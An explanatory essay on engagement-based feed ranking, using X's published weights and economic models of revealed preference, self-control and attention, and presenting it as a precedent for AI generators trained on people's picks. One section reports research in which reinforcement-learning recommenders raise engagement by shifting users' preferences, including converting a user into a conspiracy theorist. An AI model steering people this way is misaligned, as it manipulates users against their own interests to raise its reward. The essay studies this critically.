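# Feeds trained on engagement as a precedent for AI generators that learn from people's choices

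## What does it mean to say that a feed stores its users' choices?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023) shows a user. The simplest design, the reverse-chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most major platforms now use engagement-based ranking instead. Engagement means the reactions a platform can measure, such as clicks, replies, likes, watch time and session length. A machine-learning model predicts each user's engagement with each available post, and the platform ranks the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions.

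People have long disagreed about whether feeds trained on engagement serve their users. Users chose what they clicked, and the feed brings them more of it, yet many of them seem to regret the time they spend there. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from this puzzle. The dispute now matters beyond social media, because companies train AI models that write text and draw pictures on similar evidence, namely which outputs people pick. Feeds have a longer history, but what we can learn from it depends on how much of a person's choice a trained feed retains. To judge that, we first need to look at how the feed works.

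### One pass of a feed

X has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which serves as the example here. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code in May, the system gathers candidate posts when the user opens the app. It takes recent posts by followed accounts from a store in memory. To find posts by strangers, one neural network turns the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A few thousand candidates enter the process, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the larger body of code that X released in August 2026.

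A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then reads the user's engagement history together with each candidate post and predicts the probability of each action the user might take. X's description from May lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, muting the author and reporting the post. The walkthrough of the August code counts about sixty predictions. At this stage, a post's probabilities depend only on the post and the user, not on the other candidates.

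The system then collapses the predictions into one number. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of action $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that the platform has given that action, the score of a post is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i .$$

Suppose a platform counts only clicks, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. For a certain user, the model predicts a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply on post A. For post B, it predicts 10% and 5%.

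- Post A: 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30
- Post B: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.60

Post B wins with half as many clicks as post A. If the reply weight were 1, post A would win by 0.21 to 0.15, even though nothing about the user had changed. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.5.

On X, the ranking keeps the top fifty posts, a separate check drops some that break visibility rules, and thirty-five reach the feed. As the user scrolls, the app logs what happens. Each log entry can then serve as a training example, such as a user with this history saw this post, clicked, and did not reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to bring its probabilities closer to what users did. If the platform showed post B to a thousand people like the one in the example and the predictions held, it would collect about a hundred clicks and fifty replies. The next version of the model would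 learn from those responses, but it would learn nothing new about post A.

This is the sense in which a feed stores choices. Nobody at the company writes a rule that cat videos go above news. Arvind Narayanan made the point about Twitter's first code release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*: the code does not specify how to rank tweets, because models learn that from data on past engagement, and Twitter had published neither the models nor the data. X has since added a small pre-trained model to its release, an archive of about 3 gigabytes. The shift from code to model has only gone further, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* draws the consequence that any political leaning in the feed would now sit inside the trained model, where a reader of the source code cannot find it. (The institute also holds that the model does lean to the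 right. That is a claim about the feed's output, and the code alone cannot settle it.)

### Who decides which choices count

X writes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system. The weights are an exception, because somebody at the company sets them as constants in a configuration file.

Twitter published its first set of weights in 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the ranking at that time as based on predictions of ten types of engagement. The weights changed almost at once. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* repeats an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, while later lists put it at 13.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter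 replaced the original numbers, which probably explains the difference. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, reproduces all ten of the later weights and credits them to Twitter's documentation of April 2023. The fullest list for August 2026 is in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's transcription of the code. It agrees with the rounded figures that Social Media Today took from a Business Insider reporter.

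| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Visit to the author's profile | 12, if a like or reply follows | 0 |
| Click into the conversation | 11 with a like or reply, 10 with a stay of two minutes | 0.4 for a click |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
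| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested" in 2026) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights in the table multiply the predicted behaviour of one particular viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that circulated after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore a misreading. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how often an action occurs as well as how much X values it. Hardly anyone copies a link, so that prediction needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link (invented figures), the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link copy adds 0.02, even though the weight for copying a link is forty times larger.

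Changes in the weights over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Between the two releases, the weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. X may have come to value replies less, or it may have corrected for a new model or a change in how often people reply.

Even with that caution, the weights reflect a good deal of judgement. With X's weights for a click and a reply, 0.4 and 5, post A from the earlier example scores 0.13 and post B scores 0.29. Suppose the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer would report post B. X's report weight then subtracts 0.234, which lowers post B's score to 0.056, so the viewer sees post A instead. A platform with a report weight of −50 would still show post B, yet both platforms could truthfully claim that they rank by what users do.

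After the sum, X makes further adjustments that depend even less on users' clicks. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. When an author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. When the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20, so the post gains only to the extent that the model expects a reply. The company had decent reasons for each of these rules, but the users whose behaviour trained the model had no part in choosing them.

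Outside researchers know much less about other platforms. Milli and colleagues cite a report from December 2021 that TikTok's ranking predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like or comment on it. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes Facebook's ranking as inferring interests from the posts people like, comment on and watch, "among thousands of other signals", but gives no weights. X has not released everything either. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) notes that the company withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them. X's weights also change. In the August code, a second of viewing time had a weight of 0.004, so two minutes and five seconds contributed as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026, Elon Musk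 announced a ranking model that should predict viewing time more accurately and a retrieval model for posts that people read to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, X has not disclosed how much either will count.

### From behaviour to preference, and from preference to welfare

Kleinberg and his co-authors write, "To understand what users want, platforms look at what users do". Economists call what a person seems to want, judging by their actions, revealed preference. Stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Milli and colleagues, for instance, asked for stated preferences by showing Twitter users individual tweets from their own feeds and asking whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Following an account lies somewhere between a click and a survey answer, because it is an act but usually a deliberate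 one. It is also a coarse signal, since a user who follows a friend for her photographs also gets her posts about politics.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) and named it ten years later. He wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on utility, which nobody could observe. Suppose a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y instead. Her purchase reveals that she prefers x to y, so to be consistent she must never buy y when she could afford x. Later theorists showed that if her purchases contain no such contradictions, either between two baskets or around a longer cycle of them, an economist can describe her as if she were maximizing a utility function. The theorem yields a ranking that fits her behaviour, but it does not show that she is better off the higher she gets in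 that ranking.

Amartya Sen attacked the further step. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) he argued that people choose from many motives, so that an observer who sees only the choice cannot read the chooser's welfare off it. *Rational Fools* (1977) supplied the sharpest case. Sen calls it commitment when someone picks an act that she expects to leave her personally worse off than another act open to her, because she thinks it right. A nurse who finds a false claim about vaccines in her feed and spends twenty minutes correcting it might be acting from commitment. She would have had a better evening if the post had never reached her. The log records a click, a long viewing time and a reply. (Replies often do express disagreement, as Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) points out with regard to X.)

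Sen's nurse knows what she is doing, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues are concerned with people who choose mindlessly or give too much weight to the present, and so fail to achieve their own aims. These are separate reasons why people's choices may not match their welfare, and a platform would need a different remedy for each. A reminder to take a break might help the mindless scroller but would only irritate the nurse.

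Defenders of revealed preference can reply to both objections, but their replies don't justify inferring preferences from clicks. People tell surveys what sounds respectable, and if someone claims to want documentaries but watches football every night, his viewing is fairly good evidence of what he prefers. An observer who overrules a choice also needs some other standard, and may simply substitute his own taste. These are real difficulties for ranking by stated preference. But Samuelson relied on a shopper who knows the prices and can compare the baskets, while a person on a feed sees only one or two posts, and the alternative to engaging is an unknown next post or leaving. A click shows that the post seemed worth a click at that moment, but it doesn't show that the user preferred it to the others on offer.

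Research on feeds interprets user welfare, meaning how well off the user is, in at least three ways. The first is reflective judgement, or whether the user, looking back calmly, would endorse the time spent and the posts seen. Kleinberg and colleagues take this view when they treat the preferences of the patient, long-run self as the person's actual ones. The second is mood, or how happy, anxious or angry people feel during use or after some weeks of it. The third is life outcomes, such as sleep, grades, work and friendships. These interpretations parallel an old philosophical division between theories that define a good life by satisfied desires, by pleasant experience, or by a list of things that are good for people whatever they feel about them. The three can give different results for the same evening. A user who reads three hours of war reporting may feel wretched, sleep badly, and say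 the next day that it was time well spent. Researchers would count that evening as a harm if they measured her mood, but as a benefit if they asked for her considered opinion.

### Choice as a cost paid once

To amortize a machine is to spread its price over the years of its use. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science borrowed the word for a way of reusing computation. Much of statistics involves inferring hidden causes from data, and searching afresh for the best explanation of each new data point is slow. Amortized inference uses earlier work to answer later questions. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman brought the term to the study of human reasoning in 2014. The standard example in machine learning is the variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. Training produces a network that maps any data point directly to an approximate answer.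 The training takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, and each answer afterwards takes only a single pass through the network.

A person with a reverse-chronological feed has to search through the posts herself. If she follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day, she has 1,500 posts to judge, which takes an hour and a quarter at three seconds each. A trained feed immediately gives her thirty-five posts, because the model has learned the pattern in similar judgements that she and millions of others have already made. This can be called amortized choice, meaning that a trained model stores a pattern of past choices and uses it to select without the user having to choose again.

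The choices stored in a user's feed are mostly other people's. The parameters that turn her history into a prediction are learned from the behaviour of the whole user base. Her own choices affect the feed through her recent actions, which the model takes as input each time it scores new candidates. On X, they also affect it through a learned summary of her that persists between visits. If she changes her habits, the supply of candidates should change too, but some of the older summary remains. Her follows, mutes and blocks are the closest to instructions, and the system applies many of them directly.

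In amortized inference, sharing one network across all cases saves effort but loses some accuracy. Chris Cremer, Xuechen Li and David Duvenaud named this loss the amortization gap in 2018. It is how much worse the quick answer is than the one a separate search for that case would have found. A feed has a similar gap. If a woman watched many football matches because her son was playing, her history may resemble that of a thousand football fans, and the feed will give her what the fans would choose. This gap is harder to measure than the one in inference, where there is a right answer to compare against. The nearest equivalent for a feed would be the selection the user would have made with time and full information, which nobody logs.

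### What the feed does not keep

The log records what a user chose but not why. A click looks the same whether it came from curiosity, professional duty, anger or a slip of the thumb. A tap on "Not interested" is more informative than silence, but it doesn't give a reason either. In October 2026, Meta announced a feature that addresses this gap. After a user taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and a language model takes account of the answer, in the user's own words, when it ranks further posts. Stated preferences would then directly affect the ranking. Meta does not report how many people use the option or how far their answers can outweigh what they go on to watch.

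A feed has no record of how a user would have responded to posts she never saw. If a post ranks five-hundredth, she doesn't react to it, so the model gets no direct evidence that it underrated the post. X's code contains a partial remedy, which lifts one little-seen post from a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place so that the system can collect data on how people respond. What a choice reveals about the user also depends on the options she was shown, and the platform selects those options. Sen gave the example, in 1993, of a guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one had there been two.

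Other choices leave no record attached to any post. A user may put the phone away to talk to someone, decide in the morning not to open the app, or ask a friend about the news. Platforms see some of this in aggregate through A/B tests, which give two versions of a feed to two random groups of users. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use these tests to find versions with better retention, meaning that more users come back over days or weeks. A feed that drives people away may therefore eventually lose such a test. But the test compares whole feeds, so it does not show which evenings a person regrets spending on the feed. A platform can also predict an action and then disregard it. X's model estimates the chance that a user will visit an author's profile, but in August 2026 that estimate had a weight of zero.

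### Models that make the options

A proposal generator is an AI model that writes or draws options from which a person picks. Examples include a chatbot that offers two answers side by side and a programming assistant that suggests a line of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. A pick is any such choice that a developer uses as a training signal, whether a preferred answer, a thumbs-up or an accepted suggestion. The best-known way of using picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the generator is trained towards outputs that the second model rates highly. The generator then follows this stored pattern of preferences without further input from people. Its developer, like a platform, decides which picks to collect and how much each should count. A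 thumbs-up doesn't record the person's reason, and people can pick only from the answers the model offers. A generator creates its options, while a feed selects them from existing posts, and this difference may make the comparison weaker or more worrying. But both turn many quick choices into the settled behaviour of a model, and researchers have had years to observe the result in feeds.

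## Why can more engagement leave a user worse off?

Platforms that sell advertising earn more when users stay longer, which gives them an obvious reason to hold users longer than the users would like. Several researchers begin by assuming instead that the platform has no interest in profit. If such a platform would still hold users too long, then changing how platforms earn their money won't be enough to correct the problem.

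Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host, who wants her to enjoy herself, infers that she likes them and refills the bowl. She empties it again and goes home wishing somebody had moved it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been a kindness, but the host sees only an empty bowl in either case and so can't tell whether a refill will be good for her.

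### Weak self-control

The model behind the analogy divides the user into two decision-makers, an impulsive System 1 and a patient System 2 that represents her long-run self. What System 2 gets out of a session counts as the user's welfare. The user views posts one after another, and four quantities determine what happens to her.

- $v$, the value of the content, is what an average post gives system 2 while she still wants to be there.
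- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time it takes to view one post.
- $q$, the span, is the probability after each post that system 2 is still interested. Once she loses interest, further posts in that session are worth nothing to her.
- $p$, the moreishness, is the probability that a post appeals to system 1. If it does, she goes straight on to the next post without asking herself whether to leave.

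A session starts with posts she wants. Let $N$ be their expected number. She views one post, and with probability $q$ she is then in the same position as at the start, so $N = 1 + qN$, which gives $N = 1/(1-q)$. It doesn't matter which system controls her choice during this stretch, because both would continue. Each post gives her a net value of $v - W$.

Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a post fails to appeal to system 1. Let $M$ be the expected number of unwanted posts. With probability $p$ the last post carries her on to another, after which she is in the same position again, so $M = p(1 + M)$ and $M = p/(1-p)$. Each of these posts costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Adding the two stretches together gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected welfare $S$:

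$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether the user opens the app. She correctly predicts how her sessions go on average and stays away if $S$ is negative. The platform wants to maximize $S$ but can observe only $T$.

Suppose that $W = 1$ and $v = 2$, so that a post she wants is worth twice what she gives up for it.

| Moreishness $p$ | Span $q$ | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length $T$ | Welfare $S$ |
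|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions become 80% longer and the user loses 80% of her welfare. A platform that takes session length as a sign of satisfaction would count this as a great success and increase moreishness further. At 5/6 her welfare is zero, and just beyond that she stops coming, so engagement falls from ten posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user who one day announces that she is deleting her account.

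The platform could also have reached ten posts by raising the span to 0.9 with no moreishness, and her welfare would then have been 10. Both feeds average ten posts, so average session length doesn't distinguish them. Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths doesn't always help either, because $p$ and $q$ enter it symmetrically. For content with $v = 4$, a feed with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5 produces the same distribution as a feed with the two numbers swapped, with an average of six posts. Welfare is 14 in the first case and 2 in the second.

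### The content manifold

It would be a mistake to conclude that moreishness always does harm. A thriller that keeps someone reading past midnight may also be a better book than one she can put down. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + 0.8p$, and keep $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. Then

$$S = 5 + 4p - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The user's welfare is highest at $p = 0.5$, where the gain from a little more moreishness equals the loss ($4 = 1/(1-p)^2$). At that point she views six posts, one of them unwanted, and her welfare is 6, which is more than she would get from a feed with no moreishness. Eliminating unwanted viewing would make her worse off, so the amount of time people regret is an imperfect guide to how well a feed serves them.

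Once $p$ passes 0.5, the user's welfare falls even though her sessions keep getting longer. They lengthen until $p$ is almost 0.9, when she views about 13.6 posts and gains nothing. A company that runs a series of A/B tests and always keeps the version with longer sessions would help her until $p$ reached 0.5, then harm her with each further change. The company couldn't tell from the test results that it had passed that point.

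Kleinberg and his co-authors call the set of combinations of $p$, $q$ and $v$ that a platform can reach its content manifold. The platform controls only visible features, such as the share of celebrity gossip or the length of clips. Changing these features moves it across the manifold, but it doesn't know its position. Longer sessions go with better content on some manifolds and worse content on others. Kleinberg and his co-authors illustrate the first case with calculus tutorials, where the most-watched one may really be the best.

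The paper proves that if the most engaging content on a manifold is strictly worse for the user than the best content, it must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value. The second case needs no failure of self-control. Someone who wants to mend a tap might learn how from one good video or from a rambling series of ten. With $p = 0$, ten posts worth 1.3 each give a user a welfare of 3, while five posts worth 2 each give 5, yet the platform records twice as much engagement for the ten. The paper also proves that if nothing on the manifold is very moreish and everything has about the same value, a platform loses little by maximizing engagement.

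The same model explains why a break reminder could help users on one feed and annoy them on another. In the model, a mixture of two kinds of content has the average of their parameters, and a reminder can be treated as a post with no moreishness, no value and no effect on the user's interest. If reminders replace a tenth of the posts in the feed from the table with $p = 0.8$, the average session shrinks from 9 posts to 8.1 and welfare rises from 1 to 1.9. In the feed with $p = 0$ and the same span, the same change lowers welfare from 5 to 4.4.

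Several assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The model draws each post independently from the same pool, whereas a real feed puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first. It also leaves out habit, so a month of heavy use has no effect on what the user wants next month. Most importantly, it assumes that she forecasts correctly. At $p = 0.9$, with value back at 2, her expected welfare is −4 and she should stay away. If she believes that $p$ is 0.8, she expects to gain 1 and keeps returning for sessions of 14 posts, so the company never sees the sudden drop in use that might have warned it.

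The manifold is also less stable than the model supposes, because people who make posts respond to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models that response. In its model, when all users are identical, creators add gaming tricks until users get no benefit from the content. If the baseline utility of content is positive, these users would be better off with random recommendations. With two types of user, either engagement-based or random recommendations can leave users better off.

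### A click does not record how much

A platform can fail people who have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a user who always picks the best option in front of her, but the platform logs her pick the same way whether she barely preferred the item or loved it.

In each round of the model, the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth zero on average, but their value differs greatly between users. For example, if one user in a thousand is a fan of a niche item, that user values it at 999 and everyone else values it at −1. Doing something else is worth zero. The model also adds a random amount to the value of each option to represent the user's mood that day.

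A user who is shown two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, most users pick something only 76% of the time, while a fan picks the niche item almost every time. Discovering a fan can therefore raise her engagement by at most 16 percentage points, although it raises her welfare by hundreds. If fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement will never show anyone a niche item, so it will never learn who the fans are.

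One proposed policy starts by showing the user one popular item and one niche item. It continues as long as her picks suggest she is at least as likely to be a fan of the niche kind as she was at the start. Otherwise, it permanently returns to showing only popular items. Someone who isn't a fan picks the niche item in only 9% of rounds, so her trial lasts about 1.1 rounds on average, which limits the loss of engagement. If the platform values the next round at 99% of the present one, then as the share of fans approaches zero, engagement is 0.12% below the maximum and average utility is 53.4% higher than under the engagement-maximizing policy. If the platform values only the present round, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

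The size of the gain depends heavily on how the model is set up. As fans become rarer, each of them is assumed to value niche items more, so their total gain per round always comes to about 1 per user in the whole population. Almost everyone else is slightly worse off because of the trial. The conflict between engagement and utility can also disappear. If one user in a hundred is a fan, the formulas imply that the same patient platform would gain engagement by running the trial, because the fans' extra picks would outweigh the engagement lost during it. A company that maximized engagement over a long enough period would then look for the fans anyway. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme distributions of taste, using a policy with no advance information about them. Again, when only a few users had a strong taste for niche items, a patient platform lost very little engagement and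 users gained substantially in utility. The finding that a short trial loses little engagement seems more robust than the size of the gain.

A trial is cheap only if a user who wouldn't benefit from an item can pass it over, and temptation interferes with that. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment, $e$, is the good it does her, and temptation, $t$, is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest score

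$$\lambda e + (1-\lambda)\,t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. One activity away from the platform also competes for her time in each round. The following values are invented, but the situations come from the paper. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the most common value in the authors' simulations, the scores are:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
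|---|---|---|---|
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Technical lecture | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the user would otherwise be revising, the platform serves her best by recommending the lecture, which she will ignore and go back to her books, for an enrichment of 8. If she would otherwise be gambling, the best choice is the science show, since she would ignore the lecture and gamble. Adding the cat video to the science show cuts her enrichment from 5 to 2, because she picks the cat video. A single extra recommendation can do unlimited damage in this model, whereas in the model of Besbes and his co-authors an item that a user doesn't want can at worst take up a place in the list.

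One author describes ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix by post, keeping it for four months and returning it unwatched, then finally seeing it on a fifteen-hour flight. If a service recommends only what is good for people, they may therefore watch something else. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all the values should choose, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user will turn it down.

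No platform has that knowledge. The researchers estimate enrichment by combining choices with ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. They also need to know how enriching the user's alternatives are on average, and suggest asking her. Their method beat four simpler ones in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. It also did better in a test built on data from MovieLens, a site where people rate films, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assume the ratings reflected only enrichment. They point out that the theory fits Netflix or YouTube better than a scrolling feed, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

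### When the user changes

All these models assume that a user has fixed interests, which the platform serves well or badly. But what she sees may also change what she wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a simulation. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and she values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. Her preferences drift towards those that the content she expects to see would satisfy. By design, users in one region of the circle choose less randomly than others, which makes them easier to engage.

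The researchers then compared recommenders with different time horizons. One maximizes engagement at the next step only. Another uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at that moment, those they began with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

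| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole interaction, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system gets more engagement by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to engage. Judged by their original preferences, what they end up choosing has slightly negative value. The next-step system also changes people's preferences, though less, so a short horizon doesn't prevent the change even though it removes the reward for steering users. This matters for feeds like X's, which rank by the predicted probability of an immediate action.

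The penalty adds the scores in the last two columns to what the system maximizes. The paper calls the resulting loss of engagement slight, but engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of nearly 30% that a company would notice. The paper also says that the simulation was designed so that shifting users' preferences would increase engagement, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful shifting real recommenders cause. Evidence about real people is scarcer, though a randomized experiment with X's feed found lasting changes.

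When a feed changes someone, it is hard to say whether it has harmed him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. After three videos his ratings, each made when he watches, add up to +100, and the total grows with every video after that. A system that maximizes this total will therefore convert him. The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come close to doing this, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

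The natural rule, letting only the original Bob judge, has a problem if he already believed in conspiracies when he first used the system. The system would then keep showing him conspiracy videos indefinitely, even if he could have come to think better of them. The verdict also depends on what the numbers represent. If the videos are replaced with piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves, most people would side with the later self, though the mathematics is identical. Carroll and colleagues call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by the standards of every self he might become. They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each either permits influence that looks objectionable or is so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing.

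This affects how researchers measure welfare. If they ask a user for her considered judgement, they have to choose whether to ask before or after she uses the feed, and the feed may have produced the later answer. Mood has a similar weakness as a measure, since the converted Bob is content. Some life outcomes are less affected by this problem. How much Bob sleeps doesn't depend on what he has come to believe about sleep, although somebody still has to decide how much sleep matters to him.

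### Misread choices or misaligned incentives?

None of these theories shows that profit is harmless. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) reaches an equally bleak conclusion from almost the opposite assumptions. Its user is perfectly rational and has no impulses to resist, and its platform knows exactly what she wants and maximizes the attention it gets from her.

In one example, a user has to choose between two options without knowing which is right. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. Each unit of time she waits subtracts 2. The platform can send frequent, vague hints or rare, precise ones, but she can absorb only so much information at once. If she designed the feed herself, she would wait 0.11 units of time on average for a hint that is right 73% of the time, and would come out 0.24 ahead. The platform can instead make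 her wait 0.40 units for a hint that is right 92% of the time. She then comes out only 0.02 ahead, but she still waits because that is better than guessing. The platform can take the rest of her gain by making hints even rarer and more precise.

The paper proves that this holds generally. A platform that maximizes attention leaves the user no better off than if she had decided without it, even though she can leave at any time. She sees mostly irrelevant posts, with an occasional very informative one. The proof assumes that the platform can send any kind of signal, and the paper shows that with a narrower choice of signals the user can keep some of the benefit.

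*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a company that earns money from both advertisements and user payments. Because advertisements have to appear beside content, advertising revenue gives the company a reason to open more of its content to people. But better advertising technology or looser rules may weaken its incentive to invest in the quality of that content.

Kleinberg and his co-authors don't deny that companies extract value from their users, but they argue that misread behaviour would be a problem even without that motive. They imagine a public-spirited third party building a browser plug-in that re-ranks a user's feed according to her activity. The plug-in would earn nothing from her attention, but it would still favour the same moreish posts because it would have only her behaviour to go on. They add that even if profit is most of the problem, regulators need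 a model of the user to decide which practices to restrict.

That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the harm comes from each source. The most familiar complaint about feeds is that people use them heavily and get nothing out of it. This can't show which source is responsible, because welfare is zero at maximum engagement in both the self-control examples and Hébert and Zhong's theory. Comparing companies by their source of revenue is also less informative than it sounds, because a subscription service may measure its success by viewing time too. Anwar and colleagues mention that Reed Hastings, when he ran Netflix, counted sleep among its competitors.

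A better test would look at what a company does once it knows that a change has made users worse off. Suppose an experiment shows that a change to the ranking lengthens sessions, but users say, on reflection, that the feed has become worse. The company should drop the change if it had misread its users, and keep it if it wants their attention regardless. But a company that cares only about profit would also drop the change if it expected dissatisfied users to leave, so the revealing cases are those where sessions get longer, reported welfare falls and retention stays the same. Internal records of such decisions would be more useful than another theoretical model, but companies seldom publish them.

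Other observations could help distinguish weak self-control from the remaining explanations. Someone who can't stop scrolling has a reason to set a time limit that she can't easily override, but Hébert and Zhong's rational user doesn't, since she stops whenever it suits her. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people to rate their sessions and checking how the ratings change with length. In their model, sessions eventually get better with length if span exceeds moreishness and worse if moreishness exceeds span. A platform could also count visitors. If a change makes sessions longer but leads more people to stay away altogether, it probably raised moreishness, because in the model system 2 decides whether to visit. Agarwal and co-authors have since built a "System-2 recommender" based on return visits for the same reason.

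Missing information would produce different evidence. The fan of niche items who never sees one doesn't want a time limit and has nothing to regret. To detect her loss, a platform would have to show randomly chosen users items that its ranking would have withheld and ask how much they valued them. To detect a change in preferences, researchers would need to record what people want beforehand, assign them to different feeds at random, and later give everyone the same feed to see whether the differences persist. Asking people afterwards whether they regret the time they spent wouldn't be enough, because someone whose tastes have changed with the feed may sincerely say no.

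## How much of their feed use do people regret?

The most direct way to find out whether a feed serves people is to ask them when they stop using it. Three research groups have done this, following small groups of people for a week and asking about one session at a time. They asked whether people regretted the session, meaning that they later judged the time would have been better spent on something else.

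*Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) studied 29 Android users in South Korea, nearly all of them students. A background app recorded which part of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube or the Korean messenger KakaoTalk each person had open. After some sessions, it showed users a timeline of what they had just done and asked them to tap the parts they regretted. Participants answered 4,069 prompts, about 96% of those they received. They regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions they answered for (1,079) and the whole of about 11% (431).

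| App | Sessions answered for | Sessions with some regret |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 945 | 41.9% |
| Facebook | 603 | 33.2% |
| YouTube | 663 | 22.0% |
| KakaoTalk | 1,858 | 18.1% |

KakaoTalk, which people use mainly for messages, lowers the average. On the other three apps combined, participants regretted all or part of one session in three. They opened Instagram about 17 times a day on average, so if the sampled sessions were typical, the average participant regretted some of their Instagram use about seven times a day.

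The sample doesn't reflect how often each kind of session occurs, because the researchers limited the prompts for each app and length of session so that brief checks wouldn't swamp the rest. They also skipped sessions shorter than five seconds. The figures count sessions rather than minutes, so a half-hour session with ten regretted seconds counts the same as one with twenty regretted minutes.

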